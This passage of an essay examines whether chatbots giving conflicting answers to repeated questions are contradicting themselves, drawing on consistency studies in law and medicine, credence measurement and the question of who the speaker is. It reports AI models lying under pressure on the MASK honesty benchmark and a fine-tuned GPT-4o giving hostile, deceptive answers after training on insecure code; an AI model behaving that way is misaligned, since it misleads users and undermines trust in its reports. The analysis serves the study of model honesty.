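All these figures depend on the judge. Graham and colleagues had it sort every set of replies three times, in shuffled order, and its verdict on whether a set contained one position or several was the same 92% of the time. Verdicts from a much smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the main judge's equally often. The main judge also made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets with a known correct grouping, including some with one odd reply among twenty.

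They also compared the judge with software that groups replies by the similarity of their text. The software split 95% of the sets that the judge split, but this is weak support for the judge, because the software averaged 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, and would have split most sets anyway. Overall, the judge looks good enough to tell 0.06 from 0.89, but an 8% rate of disagreement is too high for ranking leading models that differ by a few points.

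Graham and colleagues used the same judge to separate chance from wording in their test of 20 factual questions, each in three versions. For every question, they collected 20 replies to each version and gave the judge all 60 together. The total spread then divides into two parts:

H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V)

Every commercial model's replies took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and for half the models this was true of all 20. Where a model's replies did spread noticeably, the average spread among replies to a single version of the question, H(G|V), was several times larger than the extra spread that appears only when the versions are pooled, I(G;V). Here G is the group a reply falls into and V is the version of the question. On easy factual questions, then, most of the few contradictions would have appeared even if every user had typed the same words.

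#### What a low score leaves open

Graham and colleagues acknowledge limits to what a low score proves. They chose the questions themselves, and their view of when a model ought to be consistent overlaps with what companies train models to be consistent about, which could make commercial models look more consistent than they are. Drink-driving and self-copying are more obvious subjects for safety training than the formalities of English land law, so a model might do worse on Ana's question than its average suggests. The researchers also have no independent test of whether a question is ambiguous.

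A sample of 20 replies can also miss a rare deviation. If 5% of a model's replies to a question deviate, all 20 will still agree 36% of the time, and if 1% deviate, 82% of the time. Because the method is built to avoid false alarms, a high score is strong evidence of contradiction, but a model with a low score may still be incoherent.

### Do larger models contradict themselves more?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to give a more worrying picture. They ran models on the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the models' error into two parts:

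error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that comes from the model's typical answer being wrong. Variance is the error that comes from individual replies departing from the typical answer. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total that is variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means none of its error is systematic. Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The score rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models scored lower on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the score stayed level or rose with model size, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy.

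Graham and colleagues object to the ratio. In the multiple-choice tests where each reply is a single letter, they show that the score for one question is approximately:

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

Here p_m is the fraction of replies that give the model's most common answer, and p_g is the fraction that give the correct answer. If the most common answer is correct, p_m equals p_g and the score is 1, however rarely the model departs from it. Applied to twenty replies to a yes-or-no question, the two measures come out like this:

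| Split of 20 replies | Entropy | Error-incoherence if the majority is right | Error-incoherence if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 0 | undefined (no error) | 0 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.20 nats | 1 | 0.05 |
| 14 to 6 | 0.61 nats | 1 | 0.43 |
| 11 to 9 | 0.69 nats | 1 | 0.82 |

The house-sale example gets the maximum score of 1 because the fourteen replies are right. If they had been wrong, the score would be 0.43, even though the twenty replies would conflict just as much.

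The same thing happens when the scores cover many questions. Suppose a weak model gets one question wrong every time and splits 14 to 6 in favour of the right answer on another. Its score is 0.3 / (1 + 0.3), or 0.23. A stronger model gets the first question right every time and splits 18 to 2 in favour of the right answer on the second, so its score is 0.1 / 0.1, or 1. The stronger model's answers conflict less often, but its score is about four times as high. Graham and colleagues re-analysed the paper's data for three families of models, using the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test. Four measures, including entropy and the rate at which pairs of replies disagree, all fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

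That settles the question of self-contradiction, at least on these tests, but Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether an advanced system's failures will look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. The share of error is a natural measure for that. They state that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher score. Graham and colleagues summarise the paper as claiming that coherence degrades with model size, but Hägele and colleagues say more cautiously that the effect depends on the experiment.

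The word "incoherence" caused much of the confusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM complained that the paper switched between its technical definition and the ordinary meaning. The paper's team conceded in a reply that the term had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In a longer reply to the post, the co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein defended the results on model size, pointing out that two of three settings showed a robust increase in incoherence. But neither of those two settings is evidence about chatbots giving opposite answers, because one is a toy task in which small networks imitate a simple optimising program, and the other is a survey of people's impressions of how intelligent and how coherent various AI models, people, animals and organisations are.

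The finding about longer reasoning is better supported. Questions that prompt long reasoning also tend to be harder, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the “Hot Mess” paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly address this concern by comparing replies to the same question. Replies with longer than usual reasoning had markedly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so they probably also disagreed with each other more in absolute terms. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes the disagreement, since a model may reason longer when a particular attempt is going badly. Giving models more room to reason slightly lowered error-incoherence for all but Claude Sonnet 4.

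### Repeated questions in law and medicine

The highest rates of conflict come from legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented and turned each into a short summary with the best arguments for both sides. They asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave different winners on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose temperature they couldn't lower, did so on 14 of 50 cases.

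All these models date from 2024, and the cases were hard enough to divide experienced judges. The models agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same arguments. The models also had to pick a winner and could not answer that the case was too close to call, which seems a milder form of the forced choice between countries. But "the first party should win" and "the second party should win" are still incompatible, and a client who relied on either would not know that the model had also given the opposite answer. Ana's question leaves less room for judgement, because a statute answers it.

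Chatbots' answers vary much less on questions with an agreed answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five attempts at each question of the American law-school admission test, which examines reasoning and reading. On an official test of 77 questions, leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of the questions. Their few errors were also the same in all five attempts.

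Agreement can therefore be a bad guide to truth. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study that asked graduate-level science questions and sampled 50 answers to each. Even where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time.

In medicine, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied a situation close to Ana's and Ben's in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three consumer chatbots through the ordinary websites. They asked each question twice, in separate new conversations, with memory switched off where possible. Doctors then compared the two replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called a pair "clinically meaningfully different" if the replies could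 lead a patient to act differently, for instance by seeking help more urgently, and "contradictory" if the interpretations were opposed or the recommendations incompatible. *Large language models for late-life depression* applies the same categories to 30 pairs of replies per chatbot.

| Questions about | Chatbot | Pairs | Meaningfully different | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 150 | 5.3% | 0.7% |
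| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 150 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 150 | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 30 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 30 | 20.0% | 6.7% |

Each chatbot gave between zero and five contradictory pairs, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In every row, though, contradictions are much rarer than differences that matter to a patient. Some of those differences would probably count as incompatible by Graham and colleagues' definition, since one adviser could hardly recommend both an ambulance and a routine appointment for the same symptoms. The true rate of incompatible advice may therefore lie between the last two columns. Xiao and colleagues don't attribute the differences to chance alone, because they left five days between the two rounds and could not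 see whether the companies had changed anything in the meantime.

Models can be consistent even where doctors disagree. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. They put each dilemma to twelve models ten times at temperature 1. Eleven of the models had a median entropy of zero, meaning that each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. Twenty-five doctors who each answered once had a median entropy of 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7.

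Disagreement among the twenty-five doctors doesn't mean that any of them contradicted themselves, and none was asked the same question ten times. But the study does show that ten sessions of one model agree with each other far more than ten doctors would. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference. Across four scenarios, the median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the doctors.

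Reported consistency depends heavily on the threshold a study uses. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* counts between 89.6% and 97.4% of 270 prompts as consistently answered, depending on the model, after running each prompt ten times. A prompt passes if the average agreement score across pairs of replies is above 0.5. If seven replies said "no" and three said "yes", and each pair scored 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, 24 of the 45 pairs would agree, for an average of 0.53. The house-sale question has the same 70/30 split, so it would count as consistently answered.

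### Many users, one question

A low rate of deviation looks different when many people ask the same thing. If each reply has a probability q of deviating from the usual answer, and the sessions are independent, the chance that n users receive at least one deviant reply is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5% and twenty users, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| Deviant replies | Chance that two users get conflicting answers | Chance of at least one deviant answer among 20 users |
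|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 30% | 42% | 99.9% |

The middle column shows why tests that ask each question twice find so few conflicts. If 5% of replies to a question deviate, such a test will miss the conflict nine times in ten. A model that deviated at that rate on 29% of questions, and never on the rest, would produce conflicting pairs on just under 3% of all questions. The small percentages of contradictory pairs in medicine are therefore compatible with the much larger share of questions on which Graham and colleagues found at least one deviating reply.

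The 64% applies to a question on which each reply has a 5% chance of deviating, and it doesn't follow from a 5% average over many questions. A model could also reach that average by splitting evenly on one question in ten and never deviating on the other nine. Twenty users would then almost certainly get conflicting answers to the first kind of question and never to the second. If a company publishes only an average, users can't tell which kind they have asked.

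The reply itself is unlikely to show whether other sessions would disagree with it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a study of two models in which replies that disagreed with the majority were as decisive as those that agreed. The dissenting replies gave their answers with a median margin of 20.52 nats, a probability ratio of about 800 million to one. Even someone who could see the probabilities when Ana's session produced "binding" might find no sign that most other sessions would answer "not binding".

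## Do divergent answers show one uncertain believer or no belief at all?

If a chatbot answers "not binding" in fourteen sessions and "binding" in six, the answers might come from one speaker contradicting itself, several speakers who disagree, or one speaker who isn't sure. Suppose something about the chatbot amounts to a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.3 that a spoken agreement to sell a house is binding. Its credence that the agreement isn't binding is then 0.7, and the two are consistent. Similarly, a weather forecaster who thinks rain is 30% likely doesn't hold contradictory opinions about tomorrow. But suppose she drew a ball from a bag of three red and seven white before each phone call, and flatly told the caller "rain" if it was red and "no rain" if it was white. Her callers would get contradictory forecasts, even though her own opinion hadn't changed.

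### The cost of a flat answer

The squared error, also called the Brier score, measures what the forecaster's habit costs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how researchers can use it to pay people for reporting their credences honestly. The formula is:

squared error = (x − t)²

Here x is the credence a speaker states, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A flat "binding" counts as stating 1, and a flat "not binding" as 0. The agreement isn't binding, so t is 0. A speaker who stated a credence of 0.3 in every session would have an error of 0.3², or 0.09. Flat answers drawn at random have an error of 0 in 70% of sessions and 1 in the other 30%, so their expected error is 0.30.

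Always answering "not binding" would reduce the error to 0, but an uncertain speaker can't know that. It can only calculate its expected error from its own credence of 0.3. If it states a credence of x, that expected error is 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x².

| Way of answering | Actual error, since the agreement isn't binding | Error that a speaker with credence 0.3 should expect |
|---|---|---|
| State the credence, 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
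| Always answer "not binding" | 0 | 0.30 |
| Answer "binding" in a random 30% of sessions | 0.30 | 0.42 |

In the last column, stating the true credence does at least as well as stating any other number. This holds for every credence, which is why the score works as a method of payment. Drawing lots comes last in both columns. Even a speaker who had to give a flat answer would do better by always giving the likelier one than by drawing lots.

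On this account, the chatbot's fault is overstatement. The answer Ben got was true, but it expressed certainty when the speaker's credence was only 0.7. If both users had read "probably not, but I'm only about 70% sure", they would have had the same advice, and Ana might have rung a solicitor before paying for a survey.

A partial belief doesn't make the commitments consistent, though. A solicitor who is 30% sure that handshake deals are binding, and who draws lots before each appointment to decide which answer to give, has consistent beliefs, but her commitments to Ana and Ben still clash. Uncertainty could explain only how a single coherent mind came to contradict itself in speech.

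### Is the 30% a degree of belief?

All this assumes that a 70/30 split in the answers reflects a 70/30 state of belief. Researchers often make that inference. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of asking a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, a researcher using this method concludes that the model is about 95% confident in that answer.

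Keeling and Street point out that the frequencies depend on settings that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. If frequency were credence, an engineer could make a model more confident about English land law just by lowering the temperature. Another such setting is the threshold p in top-p sampling, where the software draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to more than p. With p at 0.6, "No" is the only token kept, because its probability is 70%, and all twenty sessions answer "no".

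Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and a p of 1 as the least arbitrary settings, because they leave the probabilities as training shaped them. These settings remove the distortion, but Keeling and Street add that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the frequencies follow a model's credences, assuming it has any. Early training gives some reason to doubt that they do, because it rewards a model for predicting text. The 30% might reflect how often people who write about handshake deals call them binding, rather than how likely the claim is to be true.

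Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call the premise "sampling faithfulness". They observe that earlier work usually relied on it without stating it, including the 2023 work that introduced semantic entropy as a measure of a model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures that uncertainty only if the spread of the model's answers matches the spread of its credence.

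Matta and colleagues tested whether answer frequencies behave as credences should, using two-step questions such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Someone who has been told that the director is Fincher has only the second step left, so their confidence should not fall. They sampled 16 answers to each question from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and took the share that agreed as its confidence. On 31% of the questions, confidence fell when they supplied the answer to the first step. Either the model's credences are incoherent or the frequencies don't reflect them, and Matta and colleagues accept that this test alone can't show which. Some of the falls must also be due to chance, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate.

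How often a model repeats an answer carries some information about how it will behave. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models several thousand questions, sampling 100 answers to each, and then challenged each model's original answer, for example by telling it that the answer was wrong. A believer should give way more readily on answers it is less sure of. The models tended to keep the answers that had recurred more often, with rank correlations that averaged between 0.57 and 0.68 over four tests, where 1 would be perfect. But the results were uneven, and the correlation was almost zero for the Llama model on graduate-level science questions.

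One could also settle the question by definition. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses "model belief" to mean the average probability that a model gives to an option over many runs. As the number of runs grows, the share that choose the option approaches this average. The definition is a sensible shortcut for simulating how shoppers choose between brands, but it gives no reason to think that the average functions as a belief does in a person, for example by guiding what else the model says and does.

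### One number behind sixteen answers

If divergent answers showed that a model had no beliefs at all, its answer to one question shouldn't help predict its answers to others. In an essay on what he calls "LLM psychology", the computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues that an agent can't really be described as having beliefs in the extreme case where its response to one situation reveals nothing about its response to another. Researchers can test whether real models are like that.

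Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin ran such a test for *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it predicts the result of a social science experiment.

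Smolin and Wilder used sixteen separate prompts for every case. In three, they asked the model how likely the claim was, as a number, as a range or in words. In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these were the same decision in different forms. For example, the researchers might tell the model to screen if the chance of disease is at least 20%, tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or offer it a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. In all three forms, the right choice is yes whenever the chance of disease is above 20%.

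They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes depends on z like this:

log[P(yes) / P(no)] = α_j + β_j × log[z / (1 − z)]

Each prompt has its own constants, α_j and β_j, which are the same for every case. Since β_j must be positive, a higher z always makes a yes more likely. The probability that a model states varies around z itself. After fitting the constants on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder turned to new cases, hid all the decisions and predicted them from the three answers about likelihood. They also did the reverse.

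The predictions were scored by concordance, roughly how often they put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

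So the answers of strong models are quite orderly, even across separate sessions with separate reasoning. A sceptic could reply that a simple risk formula with sixteen output screens would pass the same test. Smolin and Wilder allow for this objection, since they claim only that describing a model as having beliefs is useful for predicting what it will do.

#### Thresholds and changing credences

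These results support the idea that strong models have something like credences, but they count against the idea that a model draws each flat answer at random from a fixed credence. Smolin and Wilder found that the stronger a model was, the closer it came to deciding by a threshold, answering yes whenever z was above a certain level and no whenever it was below. If z for the house sale were steady at 0.3 and the threshold for answering "binding" were near 0.5, such a model would answer "not binding" all twenty times. For it to answer "binding" six times, z would have to differ from session to session.

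There is evidence that some of the variation in a model's answers comes from differences in its reasoning between runs. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without naming a probability. They then copied each piece of reasoning into five new runs and asked for a probability. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 stated probabilities per model and domain. About half of the variation within a case followed the reasoning, meaning that runs with the same reasoning tended to give similar numbers. The other half appeared even among runs with the same reasoning. The strongest models in the study might behave differently.

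In the house-sale example, suppose that the 70% of sessions that bring up the 1989 Act end with a credence of 0.02 in "binding", while the 30% that bring up the general rule about spoken contracts end with 0.95. The average over all sessions is 0.30, though no session has a credence near that. Twenty flat answers from these sessions would look the same as twenty draws from a steady credence of 0.3.

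Asking the chatbot for a credence would separate the two cases. With a steady credence, all twenty answers would be near 30%, while with the mixture, about fourteen would be near 2% and six near 95%. In the mixture, stating credences would hardly help. The expected squared error would be 0.7 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.95², or 0.27, compared with 0.30 for flat answers. Ana would read that her agreement was 95% likely to be binding, which would help her no more than a flat answer.

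Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The evidence that dissenting replies are as decisive as majority ones suggests that the mixture is often the better description. It also raises the question of whether a credence formed during one conversation belongs to that session or to the weights. The answer depends on what makes something a single speaker.

### Bets against stated beliefs

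Pal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about whether models act on what they seem to believe. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models how likely each event was. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. If a model puts an event at 30% and the market puts it at 45%, the bet consistent with the model's own estimate is against the event, because the market's odds make that bet good value.

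No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side that its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount when Pal and colleagues offered a bet on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. The bets weren't random either, since a model mostly bet on the same side whether it was told to maximise its expected winnings or to use a more cautious rule. Something fairly steady other than the model's stated probability was guiding the bets.

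One possible explanation is that the model made two estimates from two different texts, since the betting prompt told it to form its own estimate first. The market price might also have influenced the second estimate. But a model that moved from 30% part of the way towards a market price of 45% would still have reason to bet against the event, so deference to the market can't account for many of the reversals. Small variations could account for some, where the first estimate was already close to the price.

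The two studies also use different standards for coherence. A model that accepts a bet only when its credence is at least 20 points above the break-even level would count as coherent for Smolin and Wilder, because its bets rise and fall with its credence and they could predict them. By Pal and colleagues' test, the same model contradicts itself whenever its credence is above break-even by less than 20 points. Smolin and Wilder did find that weaker models often needed a higher credence to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Such effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra. Pal and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the worst of their results may describe a weakness that newer models mostly don't have, at least on simple decisions.

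Pal and colleagues also tested how models revise their estimates. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked about diabetes, and then revealed the rest. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. This is not how one would expect a believer to respond to evidence, although the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first.

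Neither set of bets involved real money. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that betting is a poor way to discover what a model believes, because a model can't receive a payment and might not care about one. They would rather look inside the network, where they count an internal pattern as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent and uniform, and that the model uses it to produce its output. Keeling and Street report some evidence of this kind. Researchers have trained small separate networks, called probes, to tell true sentences from false ones by reading a model's internal activity, and the probes do better than chance. This shows that the activity contains information about which sentences are true, but not that the model has a degree of confidence in each claim. Keeling and Street consider the case for credences plausible but inconclusive.

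### Unanimous and wrong

Even if split answers reveal uncertainty, consistent answers can still be wrong. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash each repeated some of their errors in every extra sample. Sonnet did this with two of its eight errors. One of the two models' unanimous errors named the wrong boxer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake "self-consistent" if fifteen random samples and the temperature-zero answer all agree on it. Methods that look for errors by checking consistency do worse than chance on such mistakes, according to research cited in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026). This is to be expected, since those methods rate a perfectly repeated answer as the most trustworthy kind.

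The models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among the extra samples did. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, DeepSeek Flash stated higher confidence in the right one about 96% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 94% of the time. Agreement was higher for the right answer only 77% and 79% of the time, respectively. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. Stated confidence also shifted by 4 to 8 percentage points on average when Meyer and colleagues asked for it again in equivalent words, with the answer held fixed.

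If the chatbot had answered "binding" in all twenty house-sale sessions, the squared error would have been as high as possible, but the case that it had a belief about handshake deals would have been stronger. Agreement between sessions is evidence of a belief, whether or not the belief is true.

### Could Ana's answer be a lie?

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so we can't tell whether a divergent answer is a lie without deciding what the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty for language models. Each of its 1,500 examples pressures a model to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. They compare what the model says under pressure with what it says when nothing pushes it to lie.

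They ask the neutral question three times before attributing a belief to the model, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having "no belief" and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

The house-sale example shows what the repetition achieves. Suppose the model's answers always split 70/30, its answers to the indirect questions split the same way, and pressure makes no difference. Any mismatch between belief and statement is then due to chance.

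| Neutral questions asked | Model counts as having a belief | Chance mismatch counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% |
| 3 | 37% | 12% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% |

With one question, the benchmark would misclassify a merely inconsistent model as lying 42% of the time. With five, that falls to about 5%, so the rule is a good safeguard against mistaking randomness for dishonesty.

"No belief" is a cautious scoring rule, however, and shouldn't be read as a finding about the model's mind. The category would usually include a model that has a steady credence of 0.3 but picks its answers at random, a model that becomes nearly certain of different answers in different sessions, and a model with nothing like a belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that belief describes stronger models better.

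Whether a model lies under pressure also varies between sessions. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples when Ren and colleagues ran each one once, and it lied at least once on 63% when they ran each one ten times. A single session would therefore have missed many of the examples on which it sometimes lies.

By the benchmark's standard, the answer "binding" that Ana got is very unlikely to be a lie. She asked a neutral question, so her session had no incentive to mislead her, and the twenty answers show no settled belief that it could have contradicted. How bad the answer was still depends on what produced it. If one speaker had a steady credence of 0.3, it told Ana something it considered more likely false than true, which is uncomfortably close to lying even if random sampling produced the words. If the reasoning in her session had raised the credence to 0.95, the answer was a sincere mistake.

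### People who change their answers

People also give different answers to the same question, and pollsters have long argued about what this shows. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite interviews that asked the same Americans the same political questions in January and June 1980. One question was whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Studies with more rounds of interviews suggest that nearly all such switching is random rather than a real change of mind.

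The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many voters had no real beliefs on some political issues and picked an answer almost at random to be polite. His critics held that people have stable attitudes but vague survey questions measure them badly. Similarly, a chatbot that gives incompatible answers may have no belief on the question, or it may have a stable one that vague prompts measure badly.

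Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have reasons on each side of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. They reject both the view that divergent answers come from one uncertain believer and the view that they show no belief at all. One man they describe, Vincent Sartori, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work. His answer depended on which thought was most on his mind. An earlier question can also influence which reasons come to mind. In one Cold War poll, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% did when they were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

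Something similar happens when a chatbot's answer in a session depends on which legal rule its reasoning happens to bring up. We don't conclude that Sartori believed nothing about incomes, so conflicting answers about house sales don't by themselves prove that a chatbot believes nothing about them.

The comparison has limits. Sartori was weighing values, and no statute contained the right answer. A solicitor who wavered in the same way about whether a sale of land must be in writing would not know her job. Sartori was also aware of both his reasons and felt torn between them. The Act may never have come up in Ana's session, in which case the reasoning there would have contained no grounds for hesitation.

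## If the weights are the speaker, do they contradict themselves?

There is a simple argument that the weights contradict themselves. All twenty sessions ran the same weights, so "binding" and "not binding" came from one source. Two solicitors who trained at the same college each have their own mind, whereas Ana's and Ben's sessions started with only the same weights and the same question. The weights didn't change between the two sessions, so whatever committed them to Ana's answer was still there when Ben got his. Nothing has withdrawn either answer since, and the weights would stay the same even if Ana's session apologised to her.

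The weak step in the argument is from being the source of both answers to being the bearer of both commitments. The interpreter working for both solicitors was the source of both answers but was committed to neither. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest one reason to treat the weights similarly. They think questions about representing the world apply first to the language model, while questions about dispositions to act apply first to the chatbot, which engineers build by sampling from the model. Asserting is an act, so it would belong to the chatbot rather than the weights.

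They also look for representations in the network's activations, the temporary activity while it processes text, not in the weights. When nobody is using the model, there are no activations. This alone doesn't rule out the weights as the speaker. A sleeping solicitor still has opinions about the 1989 Act because of something stored in her brain. But given some text, the weights supply probabilities for the next token, and anyone who thinks the weights are the speaker has to explain which claims those probabilities commit the weights to.

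### Four readings of a 14/6 split

| The weights are committed to | On the house sale, that means | Does the split show self-contradiction? | What Ana's "binding" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything they might produce | Both "binding" and "not binding" | Yes | One of the weights' claims |
| Their most frequent answer | "Not binding" | No | A departure from the weights' view |
| A credence | "Binding" is 30% likely | No | An overstatement |
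| Nothing until a session speaks | Nothing | No | The session's own claim |

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats the underlying model as a simulator that generates many characters "in superposition". This might suggest that both answers are already there before the software samples either one, and that the weights are therefore committed to everything they might produce. The essay doesn't conclude that the model is committed to both answers, and it warns against taking talk of belief too seriously in simple chatbots.

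On this reading the weights do contradict themselves, but they would have done so even if all twenty answers had been "no". The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible reply has some chance of appearing. We might exclude very unlikely replies by counting only claims that appear at least one time in twenty, but a suitable prompt can push almost any claim over that threshold. If a user asks for a speech by a man who thinks the Earth is flat, the weights would be committed to both a flat Earth and a round one.

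A model can be brought to say a very wide range of things. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o, related to Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model, that researchers trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. It gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of the test questions, most of which had nothing to do with code, while models trained on secure code gave none. Examples of bad code can't plausibly have taught it political opinions or whom to invite to dinner, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights already contained the means of producing such answers as well as the usual ones. The extra training changed the weights, but carefully constructed conversations can also push an unaltered model toward such answers.

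Counting only what the weights have actually produced hardly helps, because a popular chatbot's millions of users have probably requested speeches on every side of most questions. A better restriction is to count only answers to plain questions, with no role-play. That would exclude flat-Earth claims and keep "binding", because Ana's question was plain. But a commercial chatbot answers plain questions in the character of its trained assistant, so under this restriction the speaker is the persona, which is narrower than the weights.

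Without such a restriction, the weights are committed to nearly every claim and also to its denial. Ben could then accuse any chatbot of inconsistency over any answer, even if it had told all twenty people the same thing. Because the charge would apply equally to a 14/6 split and to a unanimous answer, he would learn nothing from it about the chatbot he used.

If the weights are committed only to the answer they produce most often, they hold that the agreement is not binding, and six sessions gave an answer they don't hold. This avoids attributing a huge number of commitments to the weights, but the most frequent answer can depend on the temperature. Suppose the first token of a reply selects one of three lines of reasoning. One brings up the Act, concludes "no" and has a probability of 40%. The other two have a probability of 30% each and conclude "yes", one from the general rule about spoken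 contracts and the other from the importance of keeping one's word. At a temperature of 1, "yes" wins by 60% to 40%. Near zero, the software always takes the likeliest opening, so every session says "no". Lowering the temperature would therefore change what the weights are committed to, even though the weights themselves stayed the same.

This reading also doesn't guarantee consistency. The most frequent answer to "Is a spoken agreement to sell a house binding?" might be "no", and so might the most frequent answer to "Can a seller who has shaken hands on a price still back out?" The weights would then contradict themselves, but the evidence would be the incompatible answers to these two questions, not the 14/6 split on one.

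If the 30% is a credence in "binding", it involves no contradiction, just as a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain involves none. The evidence that strong models have something like credences makes this reading more plausible, although it doesn't show that frequencies of answers measure them. The 30% might also be a state of another kind. *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses that not every state that represents the world is a belief, and that beliefs have their own standard of correctness. If the 30% only predicts what people write, it can be correct whatever the Act requires, and somebody who knew the Act by heart could make the same prediction.

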